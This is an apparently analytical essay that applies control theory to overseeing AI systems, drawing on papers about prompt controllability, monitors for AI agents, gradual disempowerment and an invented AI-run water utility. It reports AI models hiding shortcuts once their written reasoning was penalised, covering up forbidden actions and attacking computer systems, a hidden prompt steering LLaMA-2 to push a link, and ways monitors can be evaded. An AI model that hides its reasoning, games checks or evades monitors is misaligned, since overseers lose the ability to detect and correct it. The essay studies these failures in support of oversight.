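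Like the ship's heading error, a fixed system prompt neither grows nor fades, and waiting does not reveal it. It can still do harm suddenly. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B give the same first sentence as it did with a harmless prompt, then invite the user to visit a link. Finding such prompts took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards. A test that checked only the start of the model's answer would not have detected the hidden prompt.

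The classical tools fit some newer designs better, such as Mamba models, which carry a fixed-size hidden state from one token to the next using a linear rule whose coefficients depend on the input. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) defines an Influence Score for each token, which approximates how strongly the token changes the hidden state, weighted by how strongly that state affects the output. The score resembles the product of the input and output entries in a pole vector calculation, but it ranks tokens rather than modes.

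### Steering a model by prompts

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) say that earlier theory of generative models, including that of Soatto and co-authors, often relies on impractical assumptions, so they treat the model as a black box. The state is the conversation, the inputs are the user's prompts, and the output is a score calculated from the model's answer, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A score is reachable from an opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. The model is controllable over a set of scores if all of them are reachable from every opening.

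Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues sample them at random and prove how many samples are enough. They divide the scores into N bins. If a random prompt lands in a bin with probability p, then m samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. The probability of missing at least one such bin is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. With ten bins and p = 5%, 104 samples bring this below 5%. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works. To estimate controllability, the researchers repeat the sampling from many openings and keep only the bins they reached from every opening.

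In the main experiment, three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each wrote stories at a requested level of formality. After each wrong answer, an automatic message told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. When the first prompt contained no examples, no model covered the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

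Covering the range is easier than hitting a target. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best image generator tested was typically off by about 3.5 objects. Controllability also varied with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing strings of a requested length but poor at matching a requested formality.

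These tests concern Kalman's more ambitious aim of reaching any chosen target. The models often overshot the requested formality instead of converging on it, even though the feedback included both scores. This is the result most relevant to correction. The tests used only five turns and one fixed form of feedback, so they can't show whether the swings would eventually die out or whether better-designed feedback would prevent them.

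Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts, openings and scoring method. A score that random prompts almost never produce counts as unreachable, but an attacker may still obtain it by searching for an unusual prompt. The method can therefore show that ordinary users lack control over a model, but it cannot rule out a dangerous output.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues define an unstable mode. To apply the detectability theorem, a researcher would have to identify which errors grow over a long conversation or task and show that those errors affect something people measure. Liu and colleagues mention one line of research that comes closer. It studies the stability of models in a closed loop, for example when they learn from their own output, where the concern is that the range of outputs collapses.

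### A control stack and a toy example

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, needs formal control theory. Much of this research tests particular models, so its results are hard to generalize or compare. Researchers also lack a shared description of where each safeguard acts in an AI system and how safeguards affect one another.

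Perrier proposes an Alignment Control Stack, a map of ten layers. They run from physical hardware and system software, through the AI framework, the model's architecture, its training and its outputs, to interpretability, safety and rewards, interactions among AI systems, and society. Each layer has its own states, measurements and controls. The map is meant to expose conflicts between layers. For instance, badly chosen training data can undermine a good filter on the outputs.

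Perrier illustrates the approach with a linear plant model that connects training to outputs:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the update that training applies, y is a single measure of safety or performance, and ξ and v are random noise. The example assumes that y is a linear combination of the weights, with known coefficients c, plus noise, and that nobody observes the weights directly while the model is in use. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from y, and a feedback rule calculates u from the estimates.

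With more than one weight, however, this plant is not detectable. Without updates and noise, every weight stays constant, so every eigenvalue is 1, which is on the boundary of stability for a sampled plant. The measurement shows only one combination of the weights. If there are two weights and y depends only on the first, nothing corrects the estimate of the second, and noise keeps moving its true value. If the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 0.01, the error after a million steps is typically about 10. The example calculates its filter from a steady error variance, which does not exist here because the variance for the second weight keeps growing.

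The controller can still keep y on target because y depends only on the observable combination. In a real model, the other combinations would affect behaviour that y does not measure. Developers can avoid this problem in the toy example by reading the weights, which they store exactly. But working out what the weights imply for a real model's behaviour is harder than reading them, and the example assumes a simple, known formula for this.

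Perrier considers the objection that modern AI systems are too complex for control theory because they have billions of parameters and behave in strongly nonlinear ways. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control are designed to handle uncertainty, and that even approximate plant models can give useful safety bounds. This describes those methods fairly, but they need a limit on how wrong the plant model can be. Engineers can often calculate such a limit for the vibrations that a model of a beam leaves out, but the toy example does not supply one for a language model.

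Another objection is that an AI system may exploit loopholes in any precise objective. Perrier answers that the objection applies to every method based on optimization, and that control theory at least has techniques for planning against the worst case.

### Monitors that watch an AI agent

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse an AI agent under supervision. The authors work at the Federal Reserve, and one of their examples is an agent that trades for a bank. Its state X consists of two or three risk levels, such as the size of its positions and its leverage (how far it relies on borrowed money). Without noise, the equation is

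X′ = −A(X − x₀) + d − u

where x₀ is the normal operating point, d is a push that the monitors do not know about, and u is the correction. While the agent behaves as intended, d is zero. A violation, for example after the agent reads malicious instructions hidden in a document, switches on a constant push.

Nagaraj and Lee assume that every eigenvalue of −A has a negative real part, so the plant has no unstable mode and the risk levels return to normal by themselves once the push ends. If the push d continues, they settle at a new point, x₀ + A⁻¹d. The analysis therefore covers hidden pushes but not violations that feed their own growth, such as an agent enlarging its positions faster the larger they become, because these would change A.

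Some monitors read the risk levels. Others read what the agent attempts, such as the orders it drafts, before any safeguard can block them. The second kind of reading is valuable because a controller that successfully holds the risk levels near normal also removes the evidence of a violation from them. The attempts remain visible. Let Hₓ be the matrix of the readings of risk levels and Hₐ that of the readings of attempts. Every push then belongs to one of three classes:

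| Condition on the push d | When the monitors can see it |
|---|---|
| Hₐd ≠ 0 | At once, in the attempted actions |
| Hₐd = 0, but HₓAⁿd ≠ 0 for some n ≥ 0 | After a delay, through its effect on the risk levels |
| Hₐd = 0 and HₓAⁿd = 0 for every n ≥ 0 | Never |

The invisible pushes form the subspace

N = ker Hₐ ∩ ker Hₓ ∩ ker HₓA ∩ ker HₓA² ∩ …

where ker M is the set of vectors that the matrix M turns into zero. Apart from ker Hₐ, this is Kalman's observability test, applied to the direction of the push instead of the starting state.

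The delay depends on how many steps the push needs to reach a monitored risk level. After a short time t, its effect on the readings is

tHₓd − (t²/2)HₓAd + (t³/6)HₓA²d − …

Suppose x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂, and a monitor measures only x₁. A constant push of 1 on x₁ changes the reading by 0.095 after 0.1 time units. The same push on x₂ changes it by only 0.0047, about a twentieth as much. If x₂ did not influence x₁, a push on x₂ would never change the reading.

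These classes apply to a push that stays constant while the violation lasts. An adversary who could combine several pushes and vary them over time might make their effects on the readings cancel out. Only strong detectability rules out this possibility.

### Why similar monitors add little

Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations without checking their targets. If the agent switches from a scratch copy of the software to the main version and works at the same rate, the counts do not change. Adding more counters leaves the unobservable subspace N unchanged, but a single monitor that reads the targets would reveal the switch.

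Monitors can also share errors in a direction that they do see. If each reading has error variance σ² and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, the average of M readings has variance

σ²(r + (1 − r)/M)

Five independent monitors reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five monitors reduce it only to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Such shared error slows detection but does not prevent it. However, monitors that all parse the same log can fail together if someone falsifies it.

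Protecting against compromised monitors can also slow detection. A single false reading can move an average by any amount, whereas the median withstands false readings from fewer than half of the monitors. But when no monitors are compromised, the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the average, so detection takes about 1.57 times as long.

### Detecting a violation in time

For monitors that read the agent's attempts at intervals of Δ, Nagaraj and Lee give the average time to detect a violation as

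Δ(½ + ln(1/α)/D)

where α is the tolerated level of false alarms and D is the information in each look. For a single reading, D is half the square of the push's effect divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

In the trading example, the monitors take a reading every 0.1 seconds, α is 0.001, and D is 0.2, which means the push shifts a reading by about 0.63 standard deviations. Detection takes about 3.5 seconds on average, and the correction takes effect 0.05 seconds later. The agent's leverage starts 2 units below its limit and the push raises it by 0.1 units per second, so without correction it would reach the limit after 20 seconds. By the time the correction takes effect, the leverage has risen by less than a fifth of that margin.

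If the monitors looked only every 30 seconds, the same formula would give an average delay of more than 17 minutes. To keep the average delay within the 20 seconds, they must look at least about every 0.57 seconds. Nagaraj and Lee call this requirement a Nyquist condition, after the rule for how often one must sample a signal to reconstruct it.

The figure of 20 seconds ignores the plant's tendency to return to normal. If the leverage decays towards normal at a rate a, the push moves it by at most 0.1/a, so the push alone would never take it to the limit if a were above 0.05 per second. The example assumes a much slower rate. Ordinary fluctuations could still take the leverage over the limit without any violation. A larger margin would reduce that risk, but faster monitors would not.

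### Irreversible events

An executed order, a completed bank transfer or a deleted database cannot be corrected by bringing the risk levels back to normal. Nagaraj and Lee represent such events as instantaneous and random, with an average rate Λ. The probability of at least one within time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If an agent takes a dangerous action once a week on average, the probability that it takes one on a given day is 13%. Adding monitors, changing the alarm threshold or correcting the agent while it runs does not change this probability. Only making the action unavailable to the agent beforehand lowers it.

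This result depends on an assumption that Nagaraj and Lee call commit exogeneity, under which the rate Λ depends only on which actions are available to the agent and nothing the controller does at runtime can change it. Given this assumption, the proof is a few lines long, and they present the result as a corollary of the assumption. They defend the assumption by arguing that a controller learns of an instantaneous event only when it has already happened.

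That defence holds for an event without warning, but a controller can sometimes act on earlier signs of trouble. Suppose the monitors detect suspicious behaviour and permanently shut the agent down an hour into the day. The probability for the day then falls from 13% to 0.6%, because the agent is inactive for the remaining 23 hours. Nagaraj and Lee list withdrawing an agent's permissions among the possible runtime corrections, and in practice this would also lower Λ. Their result therefore covers events that come without warning from an agent that keeps its permissions.

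Nagaraj and Lee discuss actions that take time to become final. If that time is longer than monitors need to detect the action and react, they can often stop it. A bank can create such a delay by holding transfers before they settle or by requiring confirmation. Nagaraj and Lee count this as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. They also count the hard limits that trading firms place on orders as prevention. The gateway that enforces such a limit checks orders while the agent runs, but no order goes out until it has passed the check.

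Nagaraj and Lee call their linear plant model with two or three states a "deliberate caricature" of real agents, and all their numbers are illustrative. Their simulations, which test the mathematics rather than the behaviour of any real agent, mostly agree with their formulas, although the average detection delay differed by about 14%. They also note that monitors may themselves be AI agents that need supervision. They regard calibration as the central open problem. Nobody using their plant model yet knows which pushes a real attack produces, how strongly the errors of real monitors are correlated, or how much a given safeguard lowers Λ.

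## The argument for AI-run infrastructure, premise by premise

Suppose AI systems make most of the routine decisions in a city's power, water or logistics, and nobody can follow each decision or explain how the AI reaches it. The theorem on detectability and stabilizability suggests an argument that people could still correct such a system:

1. People can state safe operation in measurable terms.
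2. The system can run away in only a few ways, and people know what they are.
3. Each of these ways shows in measurements that do not depend on the AI.
4. People can act on each of them strongly enough and early enough.
5. Whatever stays hidden settles by itself, even while people are correcting the rest.

Therefore people can correct the system without understanding the AI's internals.

For a linear plant whose equations never change, the conclusion follows from the theorem. Premises 3 and 5 together amount to detectability, and premise 4 is stabilizability with realistic limits on strength and speed. Premise 1 provides the target, which the mathematics does not specify, and premise 2 provides the plant model. A city's water supply is neither linear nor constant, so there the theorem is only a guide to what to check. Even so, anyone who accepts all five premises has little left to dispute,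 so the disagreement is about whether the premises are true.

Parts of this argument appear in the literature, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making all of it. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It gives four requirements for this: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; requisite variety (enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way); and subsystems whose goals fit the higher ones. These cover much of premises 1, 3 and 4, but none of them requires the unobserved parts of the system to settle on their own.

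Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on early control theory in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* to say that control relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. These requirements are roughly premises 2 and 3. But Manheim and Homewood use them to explain the limits of supervision, not to argue that people can do without understanding.

### An invented water utility

Take an invented town where an AI sets the pumps, doses the chlorine that keeps the water free of germs, and schedules repairs.

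| Quantity | Does an error settle or grow? | Do people measure it without the AI? | Can people act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Settles within minutes, because higher pressure pushes more water out through taps and leaks | Yes, with mechanical gauges at hydrants | Yes, with hand-operated valves |
| Chlorine level | Settles within days, as old water leaves the pipes | Yes, with hand-held test kits | Yes, but distant streets respond days later |
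| Maintenance backlog | Grows by 5% a month, doubling in about 14 months | Only partly, because the AI keeps the repair log | Yes, up to 400 jobs |
| Staff able to run the utility by hand | The shortage grows, because 15% leave or lose the skill each year | Only if the town holds drills | Yes, but training takes two years |

The first two quantities settle only if the AI keeps its settings constant. If it permanently halves the chlorine dose, the chlorine level settles at half its former value.

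The backlog grows because neglected pipes burst, and emergency repairs take crews away from planned ones. Suppose the town can hire enough extra crews to clear 20 jobs a month. A backlog of 400 jobs adds 20 a month by itself, so beyond 400 it grows even with every crew at work. If the backlog starts at 100 jobs, the town has 28 months before it reaches 400.

The town starts with 20 operators who can run the utility by hand, and it takes 8 to do so around the clock. If nobody trains replacements, the number falls below 8 after about five and a half years. Training takes two years, so it has to start about three and a half years in, when 11 capable operators remain and nothing seems wrong. An engineer who computed the eigenvalue would call the number of operators stable because it decays towards a resting value, which in this case is zero.

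Customers would notice bad pressure or cloudy water within hours, and those errors settle on their own. The two slow problems keep growing if left uncorrected, and few people outside the utility would notice them early.

### Premise 1: people can state safe operation in measurable terms

A system can meet every stated target while people lose their influence over it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people in order to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI replaced most of that labour, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and their spending would shape production less. The economy might then do well by the usual measures, with rapid growth and new technology, while an increasing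 share of its output went to purposes no human cares about.

In this scenario, every gauge reads correctly and the feedback holds the system at its target, but the target leaves out what people would have wanted. The fault is the same as marking the zero on a tank gauge 20 centimetres too high, except that nobody can measure the missing quantity.

One response is to add the missing quantities to the list. The table's row for trained staff is an example. A town that watched only pressure, chlorine and cost would consider the utility a success until it had to run it by hand. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control at a lower, less important level and keep it at a higher one. A town that no longer knows how to set its pumps, but can change the water standards and replace the AI, has kept the more important kind of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI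 Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise hold that delegation is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

These things are harder to measure than chlorine. A contract may entitle the town to replace its AI within a month, but only a trial would show whether the town can do so. A measure can also mislead once the AI pursues it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to follow existing incentives, including bad ones, more effectively. If the town pays for good average pressure, the AI can raise pressure in the valley and let the taps on the hill run dry. The average would not show this, just as a gauge on the total of two tanks does not show a difference between them. Setting a pressure range for each district would fix this particular fault.

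Premise 1 is therefore plausible for drinking water, where people broadly agree on what they want and can test for it. It is much weaker for an economy or a culture. Even for water, the conclusion covers only the quantities somebody thought to include.

### Premise 2: the ways to run away are few and known

Manheim and Homewood cite the fuel injection pump as a device that works too fast for human oversight but is safe without it. Its designers can list all the relevant scenarios and enforce limits in each. Manheim and Homewood consider such controls impossible to design if the context changes or the system's actions are unconstrained. By this standard, an AI that only sets pumps and doses could satisfy premise 2. An AI that also negotiates electricity contracts, orders chemicals and rewrites its own software could fail in ways nobody has listed.

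Narrowing the AI's permissions shortens the list, but it does not remove failures that arise between systems. Kulveit and colleagues stress that economic power can shape policy, which can in turn produce more economic power. A pair of equations shows why inspecting each system separately can miss the danger. Let x₁ be the drift of the economy away from human interests, x₂ the drift of politics, and k the strength with which each pushes the other, with time in years:

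x₁′ = −x₁ + kx₂

x₂′ = −x₂ + kx₁

An inspector who studies either system while the other's drift is zero finds that its drift decays at a rate of 1, so two regulators could each truthfully report that their own system corrects itself. But the total x₁ + x₂ changes at a rate of k − 1 times its size. If k is 1.2, the total grows at a rate of 0.2 and doubles every three and a half years.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that reinforces the risk. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. If resistance reduces each drift at an extra rate r, the growth rate in the equations becomes k − 1 − r. With k at 1.2, any r above 0.2 stops the growth.

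Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, that people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and policy, in which case r would shrink as the drift grows. Both arguments are qualitative, so neither can settle whether resistance would be strong enough. Jedlička's objection shows that the reinforcing loops alone don't imply a runaway, but not that opposition would arrive in time. People would also need some sign of the drift to react to, which brings in premise 3.

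Public reaction can also create runaway modes. Jedlička recalls the classic case of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if residents came to distrust an AI-run water supply and all filled their bathtubs on the same evening, the pressure would drop and seem to confirm their distrust. An engineer who looked for runaway modes only in drawings of the pipes would miss this one.

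The list also has to include failures that many places share. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same AI models. A town whose AI fails can normally borrow operators from its neighbours, but if fifty towns run the same AI and it fails in all of them, no town has operators to spare.

### Premise 3: each way shows in measurements that do not depend on the AI

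Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight of AI labour can work, because the work may be too fast, too large and too complex for people to follow. Premise 3, however, doesn't require people to follow the work. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a speedometer, which measures speed more accurately than a driver's senses can. It gives no information about how the engine works. People overseeing a utility can similarly use a few physical measurements, and controlling slow problems takes very little information. By the data-rate theorem, controlling a backlog that doubles every 14 months takes slightly more than one bit of information in that time, provided that the information is correct.

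The hard part is getting a true bit, because the AI keeps the repair log. If it closes jobs that nobody has done, the log shrinks while the real backlog grows, so the town needs another source. It could count burst pipes, but these are a "lagging indicator", in Chin and colleagues' term, because bursts increase only after years of neglect. It could also compare the water it pumps with the water it bills for, which reveals leaks but not worn valves.

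Inspecting a random sample of pipes is slower but more reliable. Suppose each survey estimates the backlog to within 20%. In the worst case, the first estimate is 20% too high and the second is 20% too low, so the backlog has to grow by half before the second estimate exceeds the first. At 5% a month, this takes a little over eight months. Two surveys nine months apart would therefore reveal the growth even in the worst case, well within the 28 months the town has.

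The inspectors need to choose taps at random because an AI that knew which taps they test could dose the water properly there and use less chlorine elsewhere. If 5% of the taps have bad water and the inspectors choose 60 at random, the chance that they miss every bad tap is less than 5%. The check also stops being independent if the town hires a second copy of the same AI to analyse the samples.

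Another objection is that some dangers leave no physical trace until they do harm. An AI may have copied the pumping stations' passwords or picked up hostile instructions from a document while the water's pressure and chlorine stay normal. Better water gauges would not detect either problem. People must either monitor what the AI attempts as well as its results, or rely on the remaining premises.

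### Premise 4: people can act strongly and early enough

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that an overseer can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize when action is needed and have the power to take it. Badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. Manheim and Homewood describe the extreme case, in which a person approves decisions that a computer has already made and the system has no way to use the person's judgment.

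The people in charge can also lose authority. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to favour companies that hand over decisions to AI, because strict human oversight slows the others down. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. The invented town could therefore start losing trained staff before the AI arrives.

Such losses combine with the other problems, an effect that none of the four rows in the table shows by itself. If the town's capacity to clear repairs falls by 15% a year along with its trained staff, the largest backlog it can handle also falls, and a backlog that starts at 100 jobs passes that limit after 22 months instead of 28.

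Chin and colleagues count how often a system can intervene, and whether its decision-makers use their power, as part of requisite variety. A council that could pay for extra crews but won't before an election has less authority than the table suggests. The town should base its deadlines on what it has done in drills and past emergencies rather than on its legal powers.

Some errors take effect too fast for any committee to correct. If the AI set the chlorine pump to ten times the normal dose, the water could reach the first houses within the hour. The remedies are automatic, such as a monitor that switches the pump to a simple backup controller, as in Simplex, or a pump too small to deliver such a dose. Since nobody can recall water that people have already drunk, the only sufficient safeguard is to make the overdose impossible beforehand, as with other irreversible events.

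Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. They add that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have enough margin. For each way a system can run away, the useful figure is therefore how much time people have to spare when correcting it. For drinking water, engineers can estimate this margin and increase it with spare crews, manual valves and practice. Premise 4 is more doubtful in markets or politics, where the people who would have to act often gain from the drift.

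### Premise 5: what stays hidden settles by itself

Much of what goes unmeasured in a water utility is passive. Nobody measures the flow in every pipe, but friction slows it and old water drains away. The AI is also partly hidden, but no physical law makes errors in its decisions fade, so engineers have to test how it responds when people correct it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report such an experiment, which began as an accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. In one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

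Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and that the 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

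If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter.

The theorem assumes that the matrix C, which determines what shows in the readings, stays the same whatever the controller does. In this result, the correction changed what showed. A plant that is detectable while people only watch it may stop being detectable once they start correcting what they see. The same could happen in the town if the regulator fined the utility for every open repair job, since the cheapest way to avoid the fine is to close the job in the log without doing the repair.

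Two percentages, one from the start of training and one from the end, are not enough to show whether the hidden part grows without limit or levels off. The experiment was also a single small run with one kind of penalty, so it does not show how AI models respond to correction in general, or that this model meant to deceive anyone. Even at the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. Google could count the unmentioned ones only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, which is a good reason to insist on premise 3.

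Anthropic found a similar problem when it trained a model on ethical dilemmas that resembled a particular test of misbehaviour. The model then misbehaved less on that test, but not in separate audits that did not resemble the training. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on documents about the principles the model should follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, carried over better to new situations.

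The broader evidence casts some doubt on premise 5. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of AI models, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models have often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that returns to good behaviour after each correction in testing may therefore not do so in a pumping station. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down.

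So premise 5 is not credible as a general claim about the inside of current AI models. The argument can instead assume that the hidden part can affect only things that settle, and only by a limited amount. This premise is weaker, and designers have a better chance of meeting it. Suppose a separate mechanical feeder always adds half the normal dose of chlorine, and the pump that the AI controls can add at most one normal dose on top. The chlorine level then stays between half and one and a half times its normal value, whatever happens inside the AI. If that range is safe, nobody needs to know whether the AI's errors fade.

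Designers can also remove some of the AI's hidden errors by restoring the software from a saved copy every week. This erases whatever the AI has accumulated in its own memory, so an error that doubles every day can grow by a factor of at most 128 before the next restore. It does not erase notes the AI has left in other systems, and it does not help if the fault is in the saved copy.

Neither method covers the backlog, because an AI that schedules repairs acts directly on a quantity that grows. The town has to rely on premises 3 and 4 there. It also has to check the side effects of its own corrections. For example, raising the pressure to satisfy customers on the hill strains old pipes everywhere. If that raised the backlog's growth rate from 5% to 6% a month, the largest backlog the crews could handle would fall from 400 jobs to 333.

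### What designers and regulators would have to provide

For each error that grows, the conditions combine into a deadline. Let m be the smallest error that the measurements reliably reveal, M the largest that people can still correct, and g the growth rate. The time available is

T = ln(M/m)/g

and it has to cover the wait until the next measurement, the decision, and the time it takes to act. Suppose the town's surveys reliably reveal a backlog once it reaches 150 jobs. At 5% a month it takes 20 months to get from there to 400. Nine months between surveys and six months to hire crews leave five months to spare.

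If the backlog grew by 10% a month, the crews could handle only 200 jobs, because 10% of 200 is already 20 a month. The backlog would grow from 150 jobs to 200 in three months, so doubling the growth rate cuts the available time by far more than half, and the same surveys and hiring plans would fail. At 15% a month the limit is 133 jobs, and the backlog would be beyond correction before a survey could reliably detect it.

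| Premise | What designers would supply | What regulators would check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurable safety | A safe range for each quantity in each district | Whether the list includes people's ability to take over and to replace the AI |
| 2. Few, known failures | A list of errors that grow, with the fastest credible rate for each, and limits on the AI's permissions | Links between utilities, and any change to the AI since the last approval |
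| 3. Independent measurement | Gauges and records that the AI cannot alter | Random samples, analysed without the same AI |
| 4. Timely action | Manual controls, backup controllers and enough crews | Unannounced drills, timed against the deadline |
| 5. A harmless hidden part | Physical limits on what the AI can do, and tests of how it responds to correction | Tests that the developer has not trained the AI on |

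Some of this fits existing law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, though Gaube and colleagues note that it is often unclear what this oversight should involve. They distinguish a real-time layer, in which people correct single outputs, a systemic layer, in which developers look for trends and retrain or redesign the AI, and a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. In the town, a shift operator would watch the chlorine. The developers would look for changes in the AI's behaviour, including slow problems, which the operator is least likely to notice, and the regulator would run the drills.

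The conclusion that people need not understand the AI's internals also needs a qualification, because it applies to the people who make corrections but not to everyone who vouches for the system. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents failures beforehand or in real time, from oversight, which happens after the event or at the level of policy. In their view, oversight generally requires understanding the system's components, how they interact, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change. An operator can turn down a chlorine pump without any of that understanding, but a regulator who certifies that the hidden part is harmless needs some of it, unless physical limits make the AI's behaviour irrelevant.

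### The cost compared with full transparency

"Full transparency" could mean reviewing every decision. If the town's AI made 50,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each, this would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts, far more than the 20 who could once run the utility by hand. The reviewers might still miss the backlog, because each decision to postpone a repair can look reasonable by itself.

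It could also mean understanding how the AI produces its decisions, which no utility can buy today. Lindsey says Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of AI models fully, but has moved towards work that could help safety within 18 months. Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team report a similar turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Partial methods remain useful. Lindsey's team works on monitors that read a model's internal activations directly. In control terms, these monitors measure part of the system's state that was hidden.

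Meeting the weaker condition costs less, but the expense is still substantial. Testing 60 taps a month at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours. Keeping 20 capable operators when 15% drop out each year means training three new ones a year, so with a two-year course six people are always in training. Ten days of drills a year for all 20 take another 200 working days. The town would pay for all this to preserve skills it hardly ever uses, and a competitor that skipped it would look more efficient for years. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure, which is a reason to require the testing, training and drills by law.

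The two approaches also become more expensive for different reasons. Reviewing decisions costs more as the AI makes more of them, and the work of understanding its internals may have to start again with each new model. The cost of meeting the weaker condition depends mainly on how many errors can grow and how fast. For a water utility with only a few such errors, all slow-growing, meeting the weaker condition is probably the better use of money. In an economy where AI systems create new links between companies every week, the list of errors might never be complete, and looking inside the AI could be one of the few ways to find errors nobody has thought of.
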